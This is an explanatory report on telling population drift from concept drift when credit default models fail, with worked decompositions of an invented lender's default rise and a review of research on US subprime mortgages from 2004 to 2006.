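# Separating population drift from concept drift when a credit risk model fails: the US mortgage market, 2006 to 2010

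## Default models, two kinds of drift, and the mortgage market of the 2000s

A default model estimates how likely a borrower is to stop repaying a loan. Banks use these models to decide whom to lend to and on what terms, and investors use them to judge what a bundle of loans is worth. Analysts fit a model to past loans whose outcomes they know, then apply it to new applicants. This works only while roughly the same kinds of people borrow and each kind defaults about as often as before. US mortgages made shortly before the collapse of 2006 to 2010 defaulted at several times the rate of mortgages made a few years earlier. Economists have argued ever since over how much of the rise came from a change in who borrowed and how much from similar borrowers defaulting more often.

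Wang (2026) points out in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* that the right response for a lender whose credit model is failing depends on the cause, and can be anything from no action to building a new model.

### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs to a mortgage model are whatever the lender wrote down when it made the loan. Usually these include:

- a credit score, which condenses the borrower's repayment history into a number
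- the loan-to-value ratio, which is the debt secured on the house divided by the value of the house
- the debt-to-income ratio, which compares the borrower's debt payments with income
- the documentation, meaning whether the lender checked the income that the borrower stated
- the type of loan, such as fixed or adjustable rate

A default model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a set period. Someone has to choose the period and define default. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, starts from each mortgage's twelfth month and asks whether the borrower falls 90 or more days behind in the following 24 months. Three months in arrears is a common definition of default in consumer credit too, though Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, remarks that four months might be more useful if economic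 conditions changed.

The wait for outcomes is itself a problem. Hand describes a British bank that made 24-month personal loans. By the time the bank knew the outcomes for its first 5,000 customers, it was already dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer.

### Population drift and concept drift

Write X for the recorded characteristics of a loan and Y for its outcome, with Y = 1 for default. The joint distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination of characteristics and outcome, splits into two factors:

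P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is the mix of loans: what share has a credit score of 620 and a loan-to-value ratio of 95%, and so on for every other combination. P(Y | X) is the default rate within each of those groups. The overall default rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share:

P(Y = 1) = Σₓ P(x) × P(Y = 1 | x)

The overall default rate can rise because risky groups grow, because default rates within groups rise, or both. *Population drift* here means a change in P(X), the mix of applicants or loans as measured by their recorded characteristics. Statisticians also call it covariate shift. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X), the default rate among applicants with the same recorded characteristics. A *regime change* is a lasting change in the conditions that produce the data, such as the turn from rising to falling house prices, and it can cause either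 kind of drift.

A lot hangs on the word "recorded". Suppose borrowers also differ in a trait U that the lender never wrote down, say how secure their jobs are. The default rate within a recorded group is then itself an average:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, u)

If lenders begin to attract people with less secure jobs at the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio, P(u | x) shifts and the left-hand side rises, even though borrowers with any given level of job security default as often as before. An analyst whose data include U will call this population drift, while one without U will call it concept drift. Hand makes a related point about samples distorted by selection. He argues that a model remains valid if selection depended only on X, X includes every predictor of the outcome, and the model has the right form, but he doubts that anyone could be confident of the last two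 conditions.

### Rival usages

Many authors use the two terms differently, so older credit-scoring papers will mislead a reader who does not know this. Much of the vocabulary goes back to a 1999 paper by Kelly, Hand and Adams on changing populations. According to *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015), Kelly et al. listed changes in P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y), and suggested that P(Y | X) mattered most.

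Credit-scoring authors later used "population drift" for the whole list. Adams, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Temporally adaptive classification in consumer banking applications*, apply it to any way in which future data depart from the training data, and note that some people call this "concept drift". Krempl, Hofer and colleagues (2011), in *Models for Drift-Adaptive Scoring*, use it just as broadly. Machine-learning authors used "concept drift" for the same list. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits Kelly and co-authors with three ways in which concept drift may occur, and Webb and colleagues use the term for any change in the joint distribution. This report uses the same narrow meanings as Wang.

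Some taxonomies, including one cited in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), add a third category called prior-probability shift, which is a change in the overall default rate, P(Y). But two factors are enough because, as Webb and colleagues note, P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y | X) changes.

The broad usage can obscure which kind of drift occurred. Hand followed 92,258 personal loans that a major UK bank made between 1993 and 1997, and found that a classifier with fixed coefficients performed worse over time. Because the coefficients were fixed, Hand reasons that the distributions of customers must have changed. This is sound if "distributions" includes P(Y | X), but a reader with the narrow meaning in mind would wrongly take it as evidence that a different mix of people was applying.

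The split between population drift and concept drift also depends on how one factors the joint distribution. It can be written as P(X) × P(Y | X) or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), which is the share of defaulters times the characteristics of defaulters and non-defaulters. Krempl and colleagues studied 58,039 Danish companies whose default rate rose 2.8-fold between 2006 and 2008. They fitted a model in which defaulters became more numerous but the characteristics of each group stayed the same. For the companies' legal status, the model's results did not differ significantly from the data. In this model, only P(Y) changes under the second factoring. Both P(X) and P(Y | X) change under the first, because the extra defaulters alter the mix of companies and raise the default rate among companies of the same type.

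### Calibration and ranking power

A model's forecasts can be wrong in their level or in their order. A model is well calibrated if its forecasts have the right level, so that about 5% of the loans given a 5% probability of default do default. Ranking power is how well the model places riskier borrowers above safer ones, whatever the level of default. Analysts measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, or with the KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of the two groups.

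A model can fail badly on calibration during a crisis and still rank borrowers well. If the default rate of every group triples, for example, the forecasts will be far too low, but the groups will stay in the same order. A fall in ranking power, however, does not prove concept drift. Wang notes that a new approval cutoff or a new mix of products can move the KS statistic mechanically. If a bank stops lending to its plainly worst applicants, its remaining borrowers will be more alike, so their scores will separate defaulters from the rest less cleanly, even though nobody's behavior has changed.

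### Who applies, who gets the loan, and whose loan stays on the books

Three filters stand between the public and the lender's file, and a change in any of them can pass for a change in risk.

A lender has no record of people who don't apply. Hand puts marketing and advertising among the most important reasons the distribution of applicants changes. If a campaign, or a general belief that house prices will keep climbing, draws in people with weaker prospects but ordinary credit scores, the new borrowers will look like earlier ones in the lender's data but default more often. Economists have looked for this effect among the mortgage borrowers of the 2000s.

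The lender then approves some applicants and rejects others. Rejected applicants have no loan to repay or default on, and credit analysts call the attempt to guess what they would have done *reject inference*. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap in bad rates between normally accepted and randomly accepted applicants, using small loans made in Spain by the online lender Monedo. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the 1,967 applications it approved at random. Mortgage applicants are much safer, and the size of their gap would be different, but very few lenders run such a trial, so hardly any know their own gap.

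Drift is harder to study when the lender changes its approval rules. Looser rules let in new kinds of borrowers, who have no earlier default rate for comparison. If loan officers used to reject some applicants based on unrecorded impressions and then stop doing so, P(Y | X) rises among approved borrowers even though the public has not changed.

Statistical methods can only partly correct for the missing repayment records of rejected applicants. One method gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but Kozodoi and colleagues note that it relies on recorded attributes and cannot correct for the kinds of applicant the lender always refused. Another needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the approval decision. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000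 and seen 169 of those default. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, had relied on the number of months at the current address, but this hardly affected approval and hardly predicted repayment. None of the bank's 13 characteristics met both conditions, nor did any of six tested across 1.8 million applications to the US lender Lending Club, so the data do not identify the correction. Bücker explains that lenders score applicants on the characteristics that predict repayment, so the useful ones have already shaped the decision.

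Finally, some loans end early without a default because the borrower sells the house or refinances, taking out a new loan to pay off the old one. In Tan's sample of mortgages made from 2007 to 2009 and held by Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders and guarantees them, 33.1% ended this way within the 24-month window and counted as non-defaults. Among the remaining loans, 6.4% defaulted; including the early payoffs in the denominator lowers the rate to about 4.3%. Some analysts therefore prefer the default hazard, the chance that a loan defaults in a given month if it has survived until then. The hazard removes loans from the denominator once they end, but it doesn't correct for which borrowers leave the pool. Borrowers with good credit and some equity find it easiest to refinance, so when refinancing stops, they stay and the mix of borrowers changes.

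### Why borrowers default

Most empirical work supports the account in Foote and Willen's *Mortgage-Default Research and the Recent Foreclosure Crisis* (2017), in which default takes two triggers together: negative equity, or owing more on the house than it is worth, and a blow to the household such as losing a job. Suppose a borrower who owes $180,000 loses a job. If the house would sell for $220,000, the borrower sells it, pays off the loan and keeps the difference. If it would sell for only $150,000, a sale leaves a $30,000 debt that the borrower cannot cover. Negative equity without the lost income usually does not lead to default either, and Foote and Willen describe cases in which people simply walk away as surprisingly rare.

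The rival theory treats default as a financial option. A borrower stops paying once the house has lost so much value that keeping it is no longer worth the monthly payment. The theory assumes that anyone short of cash can borrow without limit at the market rate, so this threshold is the same for everybody, and neither unemployment nor credit scores should matter. But both do. Over 40% of a sample of delinquent borrowers at Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's sister company, gave loss of income as a reason. Borrowers may prefer that explanation to admitting that they calculated whether to keep paying, but loan records also contradict the theory. In one sample of mortgages, borrowers with credit scores 100 points higher were half as likely to default.

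Rising house prices keep the two triggers from occurring together. A borrower in difficulty can sell at a profit, or refinance against the higher value and live on the proceeds for a while. In both cases the lender records the original loan as repaid in full. A model fitted to data from such years will therefore predict few defaults among borrowers with weak finances.

Foote and Willen argue that once prices fell, foreclosures went much as mortgage researchers would have expected. Analysts had failed to foresee the fall in prices, but the relation between equity and default held up. Whether this counts as population drift or concept drift depends on the variables in the model. If the model uses the borrower's *current* equity, falling prices move borrowers into groups that were always risky, which is population drift, a change in P(X). If it uses only the loan-to-value ratio at origination,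 that ratio stays fixed while the default rate at each value of it rises, which is concept drift.

### The market from 2000 to 2010

Subprime loans, which lenders judge at the outset to carry a high risk of default (definitions vary), grew quickly in the first half of the 2000s. Securitization paid for much of the growth. Lenders sold their loans into pools, and investors bought bonds that entitled them to the borrowers' payments and exposed them to the losses. Investors knew the borrowers mainly through their recorded characteristics. Many subprime loans carried a low rate for two or three years and a higher one afterwards, which suited borrowers who planned to refinance before the increase. Foote and Willen report that early research treated subprime lending and private securitization as fundamental causes of the housing boom, a view that has since drawn criticism.

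National house prices peaked around 2006 and then fell for several years. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. By the end of that year investors had almost stopped buying new subprime bonds, which ended most subprime lending. Borrowers therefore lost the chance to refinance at about the time they lost their equity. The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009.

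Fannie Mae's own loans, most of which were not subprime, show how much default rates swung. Tan needed a severe shift to test a scoring method, and calculated default rates by vintage, meaning all the loans made in one year. The count starts at a loan's twelfth month, so each vintage's default rate reflects the economy of the following years.

| Year the loan was made | Years in which it could default | Share that defaulted within 24 months |
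|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2005–2007 | 1.3% |
| 2007 | 2008–2010 | 9.8% |
| 2010 | 2011–2013 | 0.4% |

The rise from 2004 to 2007 fits either explanation. The 2007 borrowers faced falling prices and mass layoffs, and they may also have already been weaker borrowers. The 2010 figure is harder to explain by the economy alone. Unemployment in 2011 was still far above its 2005 level, yet the 2010 loans defaulted less than a third as often as those of 2004. Lenders had by then become much stricter about whom they approved, which probably explains a good part of the drop, though the three rates alone are not enough to determine how much.

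## A worked example: one rise in defaults, split several ways

This example uses invented figures. A lender records each borrower as type A or the riskier type B. Between one period and the next, type B grows from one fifth of the loans to two fifths, and both types start to default more often.

| | Share of loans before | Default rate before | Share of loans after | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
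| Type A | 80% | 2% | 60% | 5% |
| Type B | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| All loans | 100% | 3.6% | 100% | 11.0% |

The overall default rate rose from 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11.0%, an increase of 7.4 percentage points. Both the mix and the rates changed, and there is more than one correct way to divide the 7.4 points between them.

### Two orders, two answers

Suppose an analyst changes the mix first and keeps the old default rates. With 60% of loans in type A at 2% and 40% in type B at 10%, the overall rate would be 5.2%, so population drift accounts for 1.6 points. Raising the default rates then takes the total from 5.2% to 11.0%, so concept drift accounts for 5.8 points.

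The analyst could just as well raise the default rates first. The old mix at the new rates gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8.0%. With the same data, concept drift now accounts for 4.4 points and population drift for the remaining 3.0, almost twice population drift's earlier contribution.

The answers differ because a shift from type A to type B raises the overall default rate more when the gap between their default rates is wider. One fifth of the book moved from A to B. At the old rates, B's default rate is 8 points higher than A's, so the move adds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. At the new rates, the gap is 15 points, so the same move adds 3.0. The difference of 1.4 points is the *interaction*. It arises only because both the mix and the default rates changed, and it is counted as part of the effect of whichever factor the analyst changes last.

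| Method | Population drift | Concept drift | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 1.6 | 5.8 | included in concept drift |
| Change the rates first | 3.0 | 4.4 | included in population drift |
| Keep the interaction separate | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Average the two orders | 2.3 | 5.1 | half to each |

For any number of types, write sₖ for the share of type k and rₖ for its default rate, with a prime for the second period. The rise in the overall rate R is then either of these:

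R′ − R = Σₖ (sₖ′ − sₖ) rₖ + Σₖ sₖ′ (rₖ′ − rₖ)  (mix first)

R′ − R = Σₖ (sₖ′ − sₖ) rₖ′ + Σₖ sₖ (rₖ′ − rₖ)  (rates first)

In both lines the first sum is population drift and the second is concept drift. The interaction is Σₖ (sₖ′ − sₖ)(rₖ′ − rₖ), which here is −0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 1.4.

### What choosing an order means

If an analyst changes the mix first, keeping the old default rate for each type of borrower, the move toward type B adds 1.6 points to defaults. If the analyst changes the rates first and keeps the lender's old mix, defaults still climb to 8.0%, and the move toward type B then adds 3.0 points. A regulator who wants to know how much looser lending raised defaults should probably use the 3.0 figure, since the extra type B borrowers did face the new conditions, though a lender defending its policy will prefer the 1.6 figure.

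Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, are more skeptical. They consider two hospitals with different death rates and doubt that either order is more natural, or even that the two orders correspond to different policy questions. Lending seems an easier case, because a lender chooses its mix of borrowers and has little control over the economy they live in.

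Neither order yields a causal estimate, though. The 8.0% figure rests on the assumption that type A and type B would have defaulted at 5% and 20% even if the mix had stayed the same. That is reasonable for one small lender. But if every lender moves toward type B at once, and easy credit pushes up house prices that later fall, the change in mix has caused part of the change in rates. The calculation still includes that part in concept drift.

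### Averaging the orders

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the averaged split in 1955. It multiplies the change in each type's share by the average of its two default rates, and the change in each type's default rate by the average of its two shares. The mix part is −0.2 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 15 = 2.3 points, and the rates part is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 points. Kitagawa also gave a version that keeps the interaction separate. Both versions need only the shares and the default rates, so an analyst can calculate them from a published table without loan records.

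Economists more often use the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published in 1973 to study wage gaps. The analyst fits a separate regression to each group, then multiplies the difference in average characteristics by the coefficients from one of the regressions. Economists call the result the "explained" part and the remainder the "unexplained" part. When the groups are two periods, the explained part is population drift and the unexplained part is concept drift. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories, and the analyst fits the regressions by ordinary least squares. All three conditions hold here. A regression of default on borrower type reproduces the lender's default rates of 2% and 10% in the first period, and 5%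 and 20% in the second.

Regression can also handle a characteristic such as a credit score without cutting it into bands, but the analyst has to assume a form for its relation to default. The analyst also still has to choose an order, by picking which period's coefficients to use. As *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out, the original Oaxaca-Blinder scheme gives the whole joint effect to one factor or the other, and the two versions agree only if that effect is zero.

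The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the choice by averaging what each factor adds over every possible order. With two factors there are two orders, so the result is again 2.3 and 5.1. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, describe it as the only rule with four properties:

- the parts add up to the total
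- the order of the factors makes no difference
- a factor that never affects the outcome gets nothing
- the parts are linear in the quantity being split, so doubling that quantity doubles each part

Banks face the same problem on a larger scale when they explain why this year's forecast of credit losses differs from last year's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual practice, called walk analysis. The bank replaces one input at a time (the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models and so on), reruns the forecast, and credits each change in the result to the input just replaced. The steps always add up to the total, but the amount credited to each input depends on the order. Five inputs can be replaced in 120 orders. A bank can average over all of them with 32 distinct runs, two of which it already has, but each additional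 input doubles the number of runs. Some combinations also make no sense, such as last year's scenario with a manual adjustment that only applies to this year's.

Even with two factors, averaging the orders hides how far apart their results were. Quintero and colleagues analysed death rates among men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately fast heart rate, differences in recorded condition on admission raised men's death rate relative to women's by 2.1 points under the women's regression. Under the men's regression, they lowered it by 0.7 points, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, at least one part changed sign between orders in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. Most of these reversals could be noise, because only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant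 at the 5% level. But a large positive number and a large negative one can have the same average as two small numbers, so Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both orders.

With only two types of borrower, the mix part can change sign only if type B becomes the safer type, which is unlikely. The rates part, which measures concept drift, can change sign more easily. If type A's default rate fell while type B's rose, it could be negative with the old shares and positive with the new ones. Even if neither sign changes, "1.6 to 3.0 points from the mix" is more informative than "2.3".

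### What the deployed model gets wrong

Suppose the lender fitted a default model in the first period that correctly estimated the default rates as 2% for type A and 10% for type B. For the second period's borrowers, the model predicts an average rate of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, rather than the old 3.6%, because it accounts for the new mix. The actual rate is 11.0%, so the forecast is 5.8 percentage points too low.

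All of that miss is concept drift. If only the mix had changed, the model would have predicted a default rate of 5.2%, and 5.2% of borrowers would have defaulted. Splitting a rise in the default rate therefore differs from splitting a rise in the model's error. Investors who hold the loans care about the full 7.4-point rise, and can argue about whether to change the mix or the default rates first. Someone checking the model's calibration has to change the mix first, because the model's forecast is the old rates applied to the new mix. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same order to compare a model's performance in two settings, changing the characteristics first and the outcomes given those characteristics last.

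*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) gives a more general version of this reasoning for medical models. A change in the mix of patients should affect a prognostic model's ranking power but not its calibration. A default model also forecasts a later event from earlier characteristics. In the invented example, the change of mix alone would raise the AUC from 0.684 to 0.695, and the new default rates bring it back to 0.684. A lender that monitored only the AUC would see no problem, although the model now predicts fewer than half of the defaults.

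"Error" can also mean the average penalty for individual forecasts, and population drift can change that even for a perfect model. A common penalty is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 otherwise. Defaults are harder to predict for a borrower with a 10% risk than for one with a 2% risk, so the shift toward type B raises the average penalty from 0.034 to 0.048 even though every forecast is correct. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split changes in this kind of error, with a separate part for cases that were rare or absent in training. One of their models, trained on data from West Virginia, predicts whether people have jobs. It was right 70% of the time there but only 61% of the time in Maryland. Their method splits the nine-point drop in accuracy but doesn't explain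 why employment differs between the two states.

Population drift alone can also spoil calibration if the model is misspecified, meaning that its form cannot match the true relation between characteristics and default. In another invented case, loans default at 1% if the loan-to-value ratio is 70%, 2% if it is 80% and 6% if it is 90%. If nearly all the early loans were at 70% or 80%, a straight line fitted to them would predict about 3% at 90%. As long as loans at 90% are rare, hardly anyone will notice the error. If they grow to half the book, the overall forecast will be about 1.5 points too low, even though no group's default rate has changed.

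The problem would be worse if the lender had made no loans at 90% in the first period. Even a more flexible model could not learn the 6% from that period's data, and no one could tell whether the miss was concept drift.

### Adding an unrecorded trait

Now suppose that type B contains two kinds of borrower whom the lender's records do not distinguish. In both periods, those with a certain trait, perhaps insecure work, default at 28%, and those without it default at 8%. But the share of type B borrowers with the trait rises from 10% to 60%. Type B's default rate is therefore 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 8% = 10% in the first period and 0.6 × 28% + 0.4 × 8% = 20% in the second, as in the original table.

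An analyst who had the trait on file would work with three groups:

| | Share of loans before | Default rate before | Share of loans after | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80% | 2% | 60% | 5% |
| Type B without the trait | 18% | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Type B with the trait | 2% | 28% | 24% | 28% |

Only type A's default rate has changed. Concept drift is now 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points if the analyst changes the mix first and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points if the analyst changes the rates first, compared with 5.8 and 4.4 without the trait. Population drift accounts for the other 5.6 or 5.0 points. The interaction is now negative, at −0.6 points, because type A's default rate rose while its share of borrowers shrank.

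The choice of order matters less here than the choice of what to record, because the two ranges for concept drift, 1.8 to 2.4 and 4.4 to 5.8, do not overlap. A model that included the trait would have predicted 9.2% for the second period and missed by 1.8 points instead of 5.8. The lender can't tell from its original records whether it has attracted people with less secure work or a recession has hit the same people as before, because Type B's default rate rises from 10% to 20% in both cases. Better screening might fix the first problem but would do much less about the second.

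Both splits are correct for the data they use, and there is no complete list of traits that would decide between them. A further trait might account for type A's rise as well. Feng and colleagues list a missing useful predictor among the possible reasons for an apparent change in outcomes, along with changes in how people measure or define the outcome. Cai and colleagues suggest looking for additional traits that make the relation with the outcome stable again. A lender can use only traits that are available when the borrower applies. A later job loss may explain a default well, but the lender could not have included it in the forecast.

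### Loan age and early repayment

The example so far assumes that the loans in both periods had the same amount of time to default. Real loan books often don't meet this condition. Few borrowers default in the first months, so a young book looks safe.

A hypothetical lender makes two-year loans, of which 1% default in their first year and 3% of the remainder default in their second. While the lender is growing fast, three quarters of its loans might be in their first year, making the book's annual default rate 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% = 1.5%. Then it stops lending. The following year every remaining loan is in its second year, and the default rate doubles to 3%, with no change in the borrowers or in the risk at any given age. An analyst will call this population drift if loan age is included as a characteristic, and concept drift if it is left out. Comparing vintages at the same age, or the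 default hazard at each age, avoids the problem.

Early repayment is harder to deal with, because it removes some kinds of borrower more than others. Take two vintages of 1,000 loans, each with 200 weak borrowers and 800 strong ones whom the lender cannot tell apart. In their second year, weak borrowers default at 10% and strong ones at 1%. For simplicity, nobody defaults in the first year. House prices are rising during the early vintage's first year, and 150 of its weak borrowers refinance. In the second year, the other 50 produce 5 defaults and the strong borrowers produce 8, so 13 of the remaining 850 loans default, or 1.5%. Prices are falling by the time of the later vintage, and nobody can refinance. Its weak borrowers produce 20 defaults in the second year and its strong borrowers produce 8, so 28 of the 1,000 loans default, or 2.8%.

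The later vintage looks nearly twice as risky, even though the lender lent to the same kinds of people. Comparing the loans at the same age does not remove the difference. The 150 borrowers who refinanced also still have mortgages. Their new loans belong to a later vintage, perhaps at another lender, and if prices fall before they can refinance again, their defaults will appear in that vintage.

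## Holding the default rates or the mix of loans fixed: the loans of 2004 and 2006

Two papers apply the invented lender's calculation to real mortgages. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) calculates how often the subprime loans of 2005 and 2006 would have defaulted at the default rates of earlier years, and concludes that looser lending explains only part of the rise in defaults. *A Quarter Century of Mortgage Risk* (Davis, Larson and colleagues, 2019) calculates how often the loans of other years would have defaulted at the rates of the crash, and finds that the mix of loans had been getting much riskier since the mid-1990s.

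### Subprime loans at the default rates of earlier years

Gerardi and colleagues used records of about 3.5 million loans made from 1999 to 2006. They counted a loan as subprime if it backed securities that issuers marketed as subprime. They counted it as defaulted if, after twelve months, the borrower was at least 90 days behind or the lender had begun or completed foreclosure.

| | Loans of 1999–2004 | Loans of 2005–06 |
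|---|---|---|
| Average credit score | 607 | 615 |
| Average combined loan-to-value ratio | 81% | 85% |
| Second mortgage on record | 7.5% | 24.3% |
| Low documentation of income or assets | 27.8% | 34.7% |
| Nontraditional repayment schedule | 6.9% | 28.5% |
| Defaulted within 12 months | 4.6% | 9.3% |

The combined loan-to-value ratio counts every mortgage on the house. Most nontraditional repayment schedules let borrowers pay off little or none of the debt in the early years. Credit scores rose slightly, but most of the other changes made the loans riskier, and lenders also more often combined several weaknesses in one loan. Loans with both high leverage (a combined ratio of at least 90%, or a second mortgage) and incomplete documentation rose from almost none in 2001 to nearly 20% of subprime lending at the end of 2006.

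These changes cannot account for all the extra defaults, because loans made in 2006 defaulted at a higher rate overall than even the riskiest category of loans made in 2004. At 2004 default rates, fewer of the 2006 loans would have defaulted even if all of them had been of the riskiest kind. The default rate must therefore have risen within at least some categories.

This argument needs no statistical model, but it depends on how finely the analyst divides the loans into categories. It would fail for the invented lender if the analyst could see the unrecorded trait. The lender's later default rate of 11.0% was above type B's earlier 10%, but below the 28% at which one group had defaulted all along. The categories that Gerardi and colleagues compare combine at most two weaknesses. In a published comment on their paper, Nicholas Souleles suggests that lenders may once have offset missing documentation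 with other strengths, such as a lower loan-to-value ratio or a better credit score, and later stopped doing so. He therefore treats their estimate of the role of lending standards as a lower bound.

To account for more characteristics at once, Gerardi and colleagues fitted a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to the loans of 1999–2004 and applied it to those of 2005–06. It predicted a default rate of 4.55% for the later loans, slightly below the 4.60% of the earlier ones. Taken at face value, this means the change in the mix of loans contributed nothing to the rise in defaults.

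That probably understates the effect of the mix. One of the model's inputs is the loan's own interest rate, which averaged 8.38% in the early group and 7.97% in the late one. In the early data, each extra percentage point of interest is associated with a default rate about one point higher, so the lower interest rates alone reduce the predicted default rate by roughly 0.4 points. But market interest rates had fallen too, so a lower rate in 2005 did not necessarily mean a safer borrower. The predictions also vary widely within the early group. The same model predicts a default rate of 8.67% for the loans of 2000 and only 3.44% for those of 2004, before rising to 5.31% for those of 2006.

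For a typical refinancing loan in California with a low introductory rate, the early model predicts that 1.96% will default. Raising the combined loan-to-value ratio from 81% to 99% with a second mortgage raises the prediction to 3.76%, and also removing full documentation raises it to 6.17%. Actual loans with the original, less risky characteristics defaulted at a rate of 11.36%.

However, the data omitted some borrowing. Loans with a recorded combined ratio of exactly 80% defaulted more often than loans slightly above or below it, although their borrowers paid no extra interest. Gerardi and colleagues infer that many of these borrowers had second mortgages missing from the database. If hidden second mortgages became more common, the model would count the resulting defaults as concept drift.

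### Forecasts that use the actual path of house prices

The obvious candidate for the rest of the rise was the fall in house prices. Gerardi and colleagues write f for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time, and split the growth in foreclosures in two:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

df/dp is how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices, and dp/dt is how fast those prices change. An investor in 2005 could have misjudged either. To test whether anyone could have estimated df/dp in time, they fitted default models to data through 2004, then fed in the house prices, interest rates and unemployment that actually followed.

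The models estimate the default hazard. The model for the national data includes the borrower's current loan-to-value ratio, updated with local house prices. A fall in prices therefore counts as population drift here, although it counted as concept drift in the comparison of 12-month default rates.

With the national subprime data, the model predicted that 9.3% of the 2005 loans would default within 36 months, compared with 7.9% of the 2004 loans. This 18% increase is far smaller than the actual increase, because the model predicted too many defaults for the 2004 loans and too few for the 2005 loans. It also predicted that borrowers would repay 57% of the 2005 loans early, down from 68% of the 2004 loans, which would leave more loans outstanding that could default later.

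These data contained almost no examples of falling prices. Property records from Massachusetts included many, because house prices there fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. The records also follow each owner through successive mortgages on the same house. If a borrower refinances twice and then loses the house, loan data show two repaid loans and one default, while ownership data show a single foreclosure. Gerardi and colleagues fitted models to data from two periods and forecast foreclosures up to the end of 2007 among people who had bought with a loan from a subprime lender.

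| Data used to fit the model | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2004 buyers | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2005 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004 | just over half | one third |
| 2000–2004 | almost 85% | 63% |

Oddly, the model fitted to the longer period, which included a fall in prices, did worse. The main reason is that its estimate of the extra risk for subprime buyers is lower. Their foreclosure hazard is 3.4 times that of other buyers in this model and 5.5 times in the model fitted to the shorter period. Few people bought homes with subprime loans in the early 1990s, when most such loans were refinancings. A modeler in 2004 therefore had to choose between data that covered a fall in prices and data that included many subprime buyers.

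The shorter period contained virtually no owners with negative equity, so they lay outside the common support (the kinds of borrower that appear in both periods). For these owners, the model extended a curve fitted to owners with positive equity, and the curve turned out to be about right. Souleles objects that analysts could not have known in advance which curve would work.

Even when given the actual house prices, the better model missed more than a third of the foreclosures among 2005 buyers. Gerardi and colleagues suggest that lending standards may have slipped in ways that nobody recorded, or that the models may use the wrong mathematical form for the relation between prices and foreclosures. No research at the time had distinguished between these two explanations.

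### What analysts expected of prices

Analysts at the large investment banks had a fair idea of how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices (df/dp). In April 2006, one bank found that 20% of loans were delinquent in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since the loans were made, compared with only 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%. Gerardi and colleagues extrapolated the bank's estimates to a 20% fall in prices and got a delinquency rate of 35%. The actual rate for a benchmark group of subprime securities reached 39%.

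Another bank, in August 2005, attached probabilities to five paths for house prices:

| Scenario | House-price growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% | 15% |
| Base | slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

The bank estimated that the meltdown would cost investors 17.1% of the money originally lent. Over the next three years prices did slightly worse than in that scenario, and by 2008 the implied losses on comparable securities were between 17% and 22%. The loss estimate was accurate, but the bank had given the scenario only a one-in-twenty chance. Other analysts also thought such a fall unlikely. One report called a national fall in prices a remote risk, because prices had not fallen year over year since at least 1972.

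Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, made the opposite mistake. It considered a scenario close to what happened, in which house prices fell 30% for half of a loan pool and 10% for the rest, but it forecast losses of only 5.8%. Analysts at one of the banks replied that their own figure for the same scenario was more than twice as high.

In another published comment on the paper, Deborah Lucas doubts that these reports reveal what anyone believed. Banks publish research to help sell securities, and reporting a high probability of a crash would have amounted to advice to sell. Lucas thinks many investors saw the danger and took the risk anyway. The published probabilities are weak evidence of private beliefs, but the loss estimates show that it was possible to calculate before the crash how losses would respond to prices.

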